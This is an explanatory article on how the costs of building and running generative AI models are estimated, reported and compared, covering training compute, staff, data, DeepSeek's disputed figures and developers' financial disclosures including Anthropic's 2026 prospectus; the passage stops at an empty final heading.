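# The financial costs of building and running generative AI: how they are estimated, reported and compared

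## What counts as the cost of a generative AI system

Generative AI systems produce text, images, video or audio in response to a request. Each system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted by processing data. Developers pay for data, chips, electricity and staff, and, for as long as anyone uses the model, for the machines that answer requests. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) puts the cost of computing at roughly $2,700 for a small language model and $20 million to $100 million for a state-of-the-art one in 2025. These figures exclude staff, data and the cost of operating the hardware.

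Developers have no agreed rule for what to include in the cost of a model, so two figures for the same model can differ several-fold and both be correct.

### The 2023 framework and its reason for counting cost

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) proposes what an assessor of generative AI should examine, drawing on two workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. It lists financial costs as one of seven categories that can be assessed in a "base system", meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen an application for it. The other six are bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, environmental costs, and the labour of people who label data and moderate content. The framework treats the effects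 of a system in use separately. Oxford University Press published it as a handbook chapter, *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025.

Training costs fall first on the developer, but Solaiman and colleagues include financial cost in that list because it restricts who can afford to develop these systems and who can afford to interact with them. Their 2024 revision adds that high costs exclude groups without the means to train, evaluate or host a model, creating gaps between industry and universities and between countries. Would-be developers and would-be users face different costs, so a figure that is useful to one group may be useless to the other.

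The entry on cost, section 3.6 in the revision, lists data sourcing, computing for training and testing, and hours of labour as the main contributors, and suggests that researchers estimate each. It notes that existing estimates mostly multiply computing time by a standard hourly price for rented machines. Other approaches track daily spending during training, or split the total between data, computing and the technical design of the system. Such estimates depend on the size of the dataset and model and the amount of training.

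### The components

Training data has no single price. Developers copy some of it from the web for free, license some, and pay people to write or label the rest. A small model called EvoLM was fine-tuned (trained further on chosen examples) using 500,000 worked mathematics problems. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) values these problems at about $100, because a commercial AI model could generate replacements for that much. Paying people to write them, even at $1 each, would have cost $500,000. Developers also have to store the data. The revised framework cites Amazon's price list for online storage, which companies sell by volume and by the month, so the cost grows with the size of the dataset and the number of copies a developer keeps.

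Training is the computation that sets a model's internal parameters from data, and many published estimates cover only training. It is commonly measured in FLOPs or GPU-hours. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, so eight chips running for twelve hours make 96 GPU-hours. GPU-hours measure the machine time that somebody pays for, and how many a given amount of arithmetic takes depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* assumes 40% as typical for training. At 20%, the same arithmetic would take twice as many GPU-hours. An hour on one type of chip is not equivalent to an hour on another, so careful reports name the chip.

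Labour means the hours worked by researchers, developers and crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks such as labelling images). Its cost is easy to leave out but substantial. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts research staff at 29% to 49% of the development cost of four well-known models if company shares given as pay are included, and at 19% to 33% if they are not. A definition of staff cost should therefore specify whether it includes share-based pay. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, includes it when breaking down the spending of whole companies, but could not separate staff from other expenses for the developer Anthropic.

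Hosting and inference add costs after a model is released. Hosting means keeping the model available on servers, whether or not anyone sends requests, and inference means running the trained model to answer those requests. A model that few people use may cost a lot to host but almost nothing in inference. Providers usually bill by the token, a piece of text or other data that the model processes. A common English word is often a single token, and the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

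Costs vary with the kind of output. The text of a whole novel fits in about a megabyte, less than many single photographs. Video consists of two dozen or more images per second, usually with sound, so storage and computing needs rise quickly. Audio generally falls between text and video. Providers tend to charge for text by the token, for images by the image or token, for audio by the minute or token, and for video by the second, which makes the four awkward to compare. The kind of output can also have a large effect on a developer's budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the video model Hailuo 02 took about $18 million of computing to train, about 40% of what its Chinese developer, MiniMax, spent on training its released models in 2025. Their estimate for Hailuo 02 ranges from $5 million to $51 million, so the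 share is very uncertain.

### Why two honest figures differ

Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from differences in which activities they include. For example, the main language-modelling experiments in *DeepLoop* (2026), a small study of a way to build language models, used about 3,700 GPU-hours, and exploratory work left out of the paper used about 7,000 more. The lower figure is enough to estimate the cost of repeating those experiments, but an estimate of what the research cost should use the total of about 10,700 GPU-hours.

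Research compute is everything a developer spends on computing to develop models. It includes the final training run, which produces the released model, as well as running experiments, generating artificial training data, and developing models that are never released. At the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research compute spending.

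A figure can also cover less than a final training run. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the cost of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as $5.576 million and that of MiniMax-M1 as $0.53 million. The second figure covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model gets rewards for good answers, so the table doesn't show that MiniMax-M1 was ten times cheaper to make. The figure leaves out the cost of the earlier model that MiniMax started from and of further training on 7.5 trillion tokens before the reinforcement learning. The table labels the figure correctly, but the label can get lost when people copy the number.

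Building on someone else's model raises a harder problem, since part of the cost fell on another developer. *RoboSeed* (2026), an evaluation of models that control robots, contains a formula for a fuller project cost:

project cost = a share of the inherited training + adaptation + searches and failed attempts + repeated evaluation + serving + integration

"Serving" here covers what this section calls hosting and inference. *RoboSeed* gives the formula but no dollar total, which seems right because several of the terms are unknown.

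Estimates of hardware cost also depend on the pricing method. A cloud-price estimate multiplies chip-hours by a market rental price. An amortised cost charges the training run for a share of the chips' purchase price, based on how long the run lasted. A third method counts the full purchase price. Cottier and colleagues found that cloud prices gave results about twice as high, on average, as their amortised figures, which also include energy. For OpenAI's GPT-4, they put the purchase at $800 million and the amortised cost at $40 million. In their view, amortised cost suits the economics of developing models over several years, while the purchase price shows how much capital a newcomer needs. The purchase price is arguably more relevant to the framework's concern about who can develop these systems, at least for a developer that cannot rent.

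DeepSeek-V3 shows fairly clearly how the assumed price of a chip affects a cost estimate, because the number of hours stays fixed. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the developer multiplied 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 to reach $5.576 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* instead assumes that a chip costs $10,000 a year, mostly for the purchase, or about $1.14 an hour. At that rate, the same hours cost roughly $3.2 million. The paper also adds 50% to 100% for operating costs, which brings the total to between $4.8 million and $6.4 million, a range that contains DeepSeek's figure. The match may be partly luck, because the $10,000 is a general assumption and not a price for DeepSeek's chips. Still, most of the gap between $3.2 million and $5.576 million seems to come from electricity, buildings and upkeep, which a rental price includes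 and a purchase price does not.

A cost figure also depends on whose spending it describes. A developer's cost is what it spends to answer a request, while the customer's cost is the price the developer charges. That price may include a profit, or it may be below the developer's cost while the company tries to win users. Academic budgets often combine the two kinds of cost without harm. *M3Kang* (2026), a test of mathematical reasoning in many languages, lists $8,202.79 for running open models, at $2 per GPU-hour to cover amortisation, maintenance and energy, and $2,375.25 in fees to the owners of closed models. The total of $10,578.04 is a good account of what the project cost, but it gives very little information about what the closed models cost their owners to run.

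Even a customer's price takes some care to calculate. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test that made 194,400 calls to language models, recorded 22.348 million input tokens and 2.680 million output tokens for one model from the French company Mistral. At $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, the total is about $15. *Lumen-bench* treats such totals as a description of resource use, not an invoice, because prices and discounts change and because the token counts for a model's reasoning and its answer can overlap, so adding them could count some tokens twice.

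*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which scored developers' reports against the seven categories, left out the prices developers charge on the grounds that they reflect product strategy. That makes sense for measuring what a system costs to build and run. It fits less well with the framework's reason for including cost, which was partly about who can afford to interact with these systems, since the cost to users is the price they pay. It is sensible to report both figures, but never to add them together.

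### What a usable report would contain

Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that cost figures are "not standard to release for any system". They also note that counting only the computing misses labour and hidden costs, that some spending before and after release does not belong to one system alone, and that the price of every component changes over time. These points are correct, but the entry offers no formula or reporting template, so a developer who wanted to comply would not know what to publish. The categories also overlap, since crowdworkers appear under both cost and labour, and electricity matters to both cost and the environment.

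Reuel and colleagues took a step towards a standard by scoring cost reporting from 0 to 3. A report with nothing on cost scores 0. One that gives only technical details from which a reader could estimate the cost, such as the chip type and running time, scores 1. A report that gives concrete values for a substantial part of development or hosting scores 2, and one that also gives the context and the method of calculation scores 3. The scale measures how well a developer explains a figure rather than how much the figure covers. A report with a well-documented cost for one training run could apparently score 3 without mentioning staff or data.

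The table below applies the three choices above to each component. It is the author's own construction and does not come from the framework.

| Component | Physical quantity | Unit price | Period | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Tokens, images or hours of recordings, by origin | Licence fee or pay per item | Dates of collection | Free data; data from earlier projects |
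| Storage | Terabytes | Price per terabyte per month | Months in storage | Backups; shared archives |
| Final training run | GPU-hours, by chip type | Rental rate or amortised cost, with energy in or out | Start and end of the run | Any earlier model it builds on |
| Experiments, testing and failed runs | GPU-hours, by chip type | Same basis as the final run | Start of project to release | Work that also served other models |
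| Staff and crowdworkers | Hours, by type of work | Pay, with shares and benefits in or out | Start of project to release | Managers; data-centre staff |
| Hosting | Chips on reserve, in hours | Same basis as training | One month | Capacity that other models share |
| Inference | Tokens, images, or seconds of audio or video | Developer's cost; customer's price on a separate line | One month, with the date of the price | Free use; discounts |

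DeepSeek's published figures nearly fill the row for the final training run. The company gives the chip, the hours and the assumed price, and says its total excludes earlier research and trial experiments. Other developers give less. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million GPU-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss and about 6 million for the Swiss model Apertus-70B, with no dollar figure for either. GPU-hours are still useful without a dollar figure, because anyone who also knows the chip can apply whichever hourly price suits the question and recalculate when prices change, whereas a dollar total can't be converted back to hours without the price used.

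## What it costs to train one model: outside estimates and developers' own figures

Few developers publish what a model cost them, but more publish how many chips they used and for how long, which lets outsiders estimate the cost. Cottier and colleagues did this for models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023 that ranked, at release, among the ten trained with the most computation. The revised paper covers 41 such models, while the first summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), covered 45. In both versions, the cost of the largest final training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016.

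### Three ways to price a model

To calculate an amortised cost, the method they prefer, Cottier and colleagues begin with the purchase price of a chip, multiply it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and multiply again by 1.23 for the network that links the servers. Then they reduce the result for age, because newer chips offer more computing for the same money. They assume that hardware keeps about 72% of its value each year. The last step charges for the hours used:

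amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

When a training run begins, the hardware is losing value at a rate of 0.32, or 32%, a year. The loss over a full year is 28%, because the rate applies to a shrinking value. An Nvidia A100 chip cost about $15,000 in 2020, or about $30,000 with its share of the server and network. A year later, that hardware was worth about $22,000. For a run starting then, each hour of training uses up about 80 cents of that value ($22,000 × 0.32 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year).

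Cottier and colleagues also add the cost of electricity. They multiply the hardware's rated power by the share it draws in practice (75% for GPUs), an allowance for cooling, the number of hours and the price of electricity. On average, energy made up 9% of the cost of a final training run, the chips 44%, the rest of the server 29% and the network 17%.

Estimating training cost from cloud prices is much simpler. Cottier and colleagues used the rental price for a three-year commitment, even for short runs, because the quotes they requested from cloud companies were well below list prices. The resulting estimates are about double the amortised ones, and the team still expects them to overstate what the largest developers pay, since those companies mostly own their chips or negotiate private deals. Estimated costs grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, close to the rate under the amortised method, so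 cloud prices seem adequate for studying trends but less reliable for any single model.

The third method covers the whole development of a model, including experiments, failed attempts and staff. It takes much more work, and the team applied it to only four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. To estimate total computing, they multiplied the amount used in the final training run by between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. For staff, they counted the contributors on each model's paper, assumed that a typical one had spent about 20% of their working time on the model, and put the cost of a full-time year at about $330,000, including shares. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total (47% to 67% in the first summary), energy 2% to 6%, and staff the rest.

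The staff share is probably the least reliable of these. Gemini Ultra has the highest, at 49%, but its paper lists 941 contributors, and the estimate relies on a guess about how much each one did. Google also makes its own chips, which lowers its hardware costs and so raises the staff share.

Estimates for GPT-4 differ widely by method. The cloud price below comes from Visual Capitalist's *Charted*, which reproduces estimates from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index and adjusts them for inflation. Cottier and colleagues put hardware costs at $90 million over GPT-4's whole development. If hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total, as it did for their four models, the full cost was roughly $140 million to $190 million.

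| Basis | GPT-4 | What it is good for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | $40 million | The cost of one run to a developer that owns its chips | Experiments, staff, data, buildings |
| Cloud price | $79 million | Comparing models when only the chip-hours are known | Private discounts, experiments, staff, data |
| Whole development | Roughly $140 million to $190 million | The cost of inventing the model as well as training it | Data, buildings, data-centre staff |
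| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million | The capital needed to own such a cluster | Electricity, and the value of the chips after the run |

All of these estimates are rough. For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues put the true amortised cost at 0.3 to 4 times their estimate, which for GPT-4 means $12 million to $160 million. They could check their estimates against only two models, and the amortised figure was too low for both. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, against a cloud-price estimate of $1.5 million and an amortised estimate of $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model from an international group of researchers, the project's budget suggests about $1.2 million for the final run, against a cloud-price estimate of about $2 million and an amortised estimate of $0.8 million to $0.9 million. Two models are a small test, but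 if anything they suggest that the $40 million estimate for GPT-4 is too low.

### Has anyone spent a billion dollars on one run?

Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train at the start of 2027, based on growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023. They also cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run as early as 2024.

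No publicly known training run has an estimated cost of $1 billion or more. As of September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million, compared with the roughly $300 million that the trend predicted for that date. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, charts Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, and the highest cost it shows is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times that of GPT-4.

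The database has cost estimates for only some models, and a developer that publishes nothing about its chips may never appear in it, so it can't show that costs have levelled off. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or a billion dollars about every nine days. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, faster than the 2024 paper found. The same page estimates that training computation grows 5 times a year and that chips deliver 1.49 times as much computation per dollar each year, which implies that costs grow at a similar rate, about 3.4 times a year. The forecast may well have come true already, but no public estimate confirms it.

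The Grok 4 estimate is also less reliable than it looks. Epoch AI calculated the cost in two ways, from rental prices and from depreciation plus power, and got $490 million both times. But both calculations use the same figure of 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, which Epoch AI inferred from xAI's vague public statements and from assumptions about how far the company had scaled up from Grok 3. Any error in that figure would change both results by about the same proportion.

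### Estimating cost from the arithmetic

Sometimes nobody outside the company knows the chip-hours. An estimator can then start from the number of arithmetic operations and work out how long the chips would need. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The part in brackets is the number of operations one chip actually completes in an hour. Dividing the total number of operations by it gives GPU-hours, and multiplying those by the price per GPU-hour gives the cost in dollars.

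DeepSeek-V3 is a good example because its developer published enough to check the estimate. A common rule is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each token of training data. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 37 billion by 14.8 trillion gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market and which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers.

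Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 for the main part of training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A chip's peak speed depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each number. With 8-bit numbers, they put the H800's peak at 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Precision | Utilisation | Price per hour | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.35 | $2 | 2.65 million | $5.3 million |
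| 16-bit | 0.15 | $3 | 6.18 million | $18.5 million |
| 8-bit | 0.35 | $2 | 1.73 million | $3.5 million |
| 8-bit | 0.15 | $3 | 4.04 million | $12.1 million |

An outsider who knew the size of the model, the amount of data and the type of chip could still have estimated the training cost at anywhere from $3.5 million to $18.5 million. For many models, the number of operations is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels its records by confidence. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 30.

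The estimate in the first row of the table is very close to DeepSeek's own figures of 2.788 million GPU-hours and $5.576 million, but partly by luck. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and an estimator who knew that and still assumed 35% utilisation would have arrived at $3.5 million. DeepSeek's published hours imply a utilisation of 33% measured against the 16-bit peak, or 22% against the 8-bit peak. A utilisation figure therefore means little without the numerical precision of the peak it is measured against.

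The same backwards calculation can help check other estimates. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million H100-hours, imply 57% utilisation at 16-bit precision. That seems high for such a large run. Either xAI used 8-bit arithmetic for part of it or one of the two figures is inaccurate.

### The argument over DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The arithmetic behind DeepSeek's figure is sound, but there was a dispute over how people interpreted it. In a typical case, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (February 2025) reports that DeepSeek apparently trained V3 in two months for about $5.6 million, one fiftieth of the cost of comparable models.

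If DeepSeek's model cost one fiftieth as much as a comparable model, the comparable model cost about $280 million. DeepSeek's figure is the rental price of the final training run. On that basis, GPT-4 cost $79 million, about 14 times as much. Using GPT-4's amortised cost instead gives a ratio of 7, and using the purchase price of its chips gives a ratio of more than 140. Even the ratio of 14 reflects more than DeepSeek's skill, since GPT-4 was almost two years older and OpenAI trained it on older chips.

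DeepSeek had stated in its V3 report that the figure left out earlier research and trial experiments. The German technology site heise online pointed out in *DeepSeek* that the $2 an hour is also a hypothetical rent, and added that the training figure was probably a small part of the total bill. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s. Cottier and colleagues found that buying a cluster costs ten to a hundred times the amortised cost of one run on it, so DeepSeek's hardware alone probably cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

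Some critics wrote as if DeepSeek had misled people. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* argued that the numbers in circulation were "not yet true", but its author later added a note that this was aimed mainly at the public reaction, because DeepSeek had been explicit about what its figure excluded. That seems the fairer reading. The $5.576 million is a reasonable estimate of the cost of renting the chips and repeating the final run, for someone who already has the data and knows exactly what to do. It does not cover what DeepSeek spent to get to that point.

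People probably misread DeepSeek's figure because there was little to compare it with. DeepSeek gave a precise dollar amount for one run, while its American rivals had given vaguer, broader figures. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* cites OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. That phrase could cover much more than one final run. Anyone comparing the two numbers would conclude that DeepSeek had done the same job for a twentieth of the money or less. Investors sold technology stocks heavily in January 2025 after DeepSeek's releases.

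The confusion returned in September 2025 with an even smaller number. DeepSeek had released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, in January of that year without a cost. The journal *Nature* then published a revised version of the paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a training cost of $294,000. The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), splits this into three parts, all at $2 per H800-hour:

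| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a first version trained by reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers for further training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, which matches the reported 101,000 and 41,000 chip-hours. The $294,000 covers only the training added to the V3 base model. Including V3's $5.576 million brings the total to about $5.9 million, and R1's own stages account for 5% of that. The paper also mentions earlier experiments with a smaller model on A100 chips and human annotators who checked some of the training examples, but it gives no cost for either.

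Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* added the cost of V3 to the $294,000 for R1 and noted that the total was still far below the tens of millions that rival models had reportedly cost. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also warned that the figure left out V3, and reported outside estimates for V3 that ranged from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000 with Amodei's prediction that a new model could one day cost $100 billion, and concluded that DeepSeek had refuted it. That conclusion doesn't follow, because Amodei was predicting the cost of future frontier models, and a cheap final stage of training on top of an existing model has almost no bearing on that.

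### How much computing goes into the final run

Cost estimates that leave out experiments can omit much of a developer's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, the latter two both Chinese developers.

The totals for the two Chinese companies, $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, come from documents they filed before selling shares, and each covers twelve months. Denain and Wu then listed the models each company released in a window starting one quarter later, because they assumed that companies spend the money some months before a release. They priced each model's final run with the formula above. For OpenAI, they reused an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about $5 billion in research compute in 2024.

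Because utilisation, price and sometimes the number of operations were uncertain, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. Each draw applied one utilisation and one price to all the models, so errors did not cancel out between models, and the resulting ranges are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%, and the difference from the other two companies nearly disappears. Denain and Wu consider 12.2% a lower bound because they could not remove the research on Hailuo from the total. The assumptions about reinforcement learning are also shaky. The main text gives a utilisation of 0.05 to 0.20, but the appendix gives 0.01 to 0.10. At 0.01, the same training costs five times as much as at 0.05.

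Z.ai's true share may be lower than 12.3%, because its total includes only fees to outside computing providers and leaves out any research on the company's own machines.

All three percentages are shares of spending, and Denain and Wu caution that the shares of computing operations could be different. During research, chips more often sit idle while failed jobs are restarted or people fix errors. If final runs took 10% of the money at 30% utilisation and everything else ran at 15%, final runs would perform about 18% of the operations. The percentages are therefore an unreliable guide for a regulator who wants to know how much computation went into a model.

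Denain and Wu also asked whether companies behind the frontier can spend less on experiments by copying what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and data from three companies is too little to settle the question.

The percentages suggest that the whole-development figure for GPT-4 may be too low. Cottier and colleagues assumed that all the computing for a model came to between 1.2 and 4 times its final run. Denain and Wu's percentages imply totals of 4.4 times the final runs at MiniMax, 8 times at Z.ai and 10 times at OpenAI, all above that range. Part of the gap arises because a company's research compute includes models it never released and work for future ones. Still, 2.2 now looks low as a typical multiple, at least for estimating what a company's whole research programme costs per released model. The same ratios would put the research compute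 behind DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million run at roughly $25 million to $58 million, though three other companies may be a poor guide to DeepSeek.

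## What developers and their accounts disclose

DeepSeek is unusual in publishing even a partial cost. Between July and October 2025, Reuel and colleagues collected what developers had published alongside 186 new models and scored it from 0 to 3 in each of seven categories. They also scored 248 later sources, 211 of which were produced entirely by outsiders, and interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models.

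They give average scores for each quarter. Weighting those by the number of models in each quarter gives these averages for developers' own reports:

| Category | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 0.91 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.72 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 |
| Financial costs | 0.54 |
| Privacy | 0.28 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.12 |

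A report can score 1 for technical details alone, such as chip type and running time, so an average of 0.54 means that at least 86 of the 186 reports lacked even these details and gave no other information on cost. The average fell from 0.66 for models released in 2023 to 0.53 in 2024 and 0.36 in the first three quarters of 2025.

Some of the richest developers disclose the least about their financial costs. DeepSeek's reports averaged a score of 1.4 and Meta's 1.0, but OpenAI's averaged 0.24 and Anthropic's 0.22, so at least three quarters of the reports from each of the last two developers scored 0.

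Outside evaluations scored 2.64 on average across the seven categories and were more detailed than developers' reports in every one. But the comparison favors outside evaluations, because Reuel and colleagues found them by searching for evaluations in each category, whereas they counted a developer's report even if it skipped the category entirely. Even a detailed outside study of cost depends on the developer, because only the developer knows how many chips ran and for how long. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on 100 indicators, has also found uneven reporting, although the edition that Reuel and colleagues compare with their survey covered only 14 models.

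One company interviewee said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Regulation doesn't seem to force anyone to publish what a model cost. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computation and energy used in training, but only for regulators, not the public. California's law on frontier models uses an amount of computation to decide which models it covers, and requires developers to publish safety documents. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

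A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a prospectus that includes its accounts. Several AI developers have done so for share sales in 2026, and the filings of MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic contain much better cost data than their model reports. Z.ai averaged only 0.14 in the survey, but its prospectus is among the most informative documents on AI costs that any developer has published.

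### MiniMax and Z.ai

Both Chinese companies listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI extracted these figures from their filings:

| | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $53 million | $27 million |
| Research compute | $142 million (45% of expenses) | $183 million (59%) |
| Inference compute | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
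| Other | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
| Total expenses | $314 million | $312 million |

The totals cover different periods, which makes the companies' spending look more similar than it was. Z.ai spent about $30 million a month on research compute and MiniMax about $16 million. Expenses include share-based pay but exclude financing costs. Denain and Wu's twelve-month total for MiniMax, $141 million, is no higher than the nine-month total here, which suggests that the two counts use different time windows or definitions.

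These filings are most useful for separating spending on computing for research from spending on computing for customers. The ratio of research compute spending to inference spending was almost four to one at MiniMax and twenty to one at Z.ai. Both companies were small and had few paying customers, so these ratios are probably a bad guide to spending at a developer with billions of dollars in sales.

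### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, contains the company's first public audited accounts. An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter results. The largest operating expense is compute and infrastructure. It rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

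The table below combines that figure with figures from three sources. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) gives the 2025 total, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the second-quarter cost, and Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*, gives the third-quarter cost and quarterly revenue. The first-quarter cost is the half-year cost minus the second-quarter cost.

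| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $7.3 billion | $4.6 billion | $1.60 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.4 billion | $4.7 billion | $0.72 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | $0.58 |

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's 2023 spending at $433 million. At the third-quarter rate, the company spent that much about every four days.

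Higher prices explain part of the 77% jump in Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) explain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that about $5 billion of the $9.9 billion went on short-term capacity, which cost well above the rates in Anthropic's long-term contracts. Anthropic usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and a company that runs short has to pay the current market price. An outsider who knew Anthropic's exact chip-hours for that quarter and priced them at long-term rates would have underestimated the cost.

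Anthropic's headline loss is a poor measure of what AI costs. The company lost $104.0 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but its operating loss was $1.3 billion. A rise in the company's valuation accounts for $94.3 billion of the headline loss. Anthropic owes shares to some of its lenders, and accounting rules treat the increase in those shares' value as a loss, although no cash left the company.

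Anthropic doesn't seem to split its compute line between training and inference in the way reported for MiniMax and Z.ai. Sacra points out that the line includes more than the cost of serving customers, so it can't establish a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sells). Palazzolo's newsletter on the prospectus, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a margin in its headline. If 85% meant that serving customers took 15% of revenue, inference would account for about $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion compute line in the first half, and most of the rest would be research. This split is a guess, not a disclosure, because a margin that left out free users, for example, would make the inference figure too low.

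Later amendments don't appear to have settled it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, added a price range of $70 to $78 a share. You's analysis, which Epoch AI published the next day, still uses a single total for compute and infrastructure.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* credits the journalist Ed Zitron with obtaining them and the Financial Times with verifying them. The accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with nearly half of the costs paid to Microsoft. Microsoft is both OpenAI's largest supplier of computing and an investor in it, so the prices between them may differ from what an unrelated customer would pay.

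### Testing an outside estimate

Before the prospectus came out, Epoch AI had estimated Anthropic's 2025 computing costs from press reports. It took the figure for research compute, $4.1 billion, from The Information. For inference, it used the same outlet's report of a 40% gross margin, which means that 60% of the $4.5 billion in revenue, or $2.7 billion, went on serving customers. It called the estimates "somewhat speculative".

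| 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate | Anthropic's accounts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $4.6 billion | 2% too low |
| All computing | $6.8 billion | $7.3 billion | 7% too low |
| Everything else | $2.9 billion | $5.3 billion | 45% too low |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion | 23% too low |

The figures from the accounts come from Dina, who relied on Reuters' reading of the draft prospectus. Epoch AI's estimate of computing costs was very close, especially as "infrastructure" may include items Epoch AI did not mean to count. Its estimate of other costs was much further off, probably because it worked back from a projected loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Companies often exclude share-based pay from that measure too, and at Anthropic such pay could easily run to billions of dollars.

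This comparison tests only the total, however. If research had cost $5 billion and inference $2.3 billion, the total would match the accounts just as well. The comparison also covers only one company in one year, and the estimate used figures leaked from that company. It gives some reason to trust estimates based on good leaks, but not those based on guesses about chips.

### Commitments and leases

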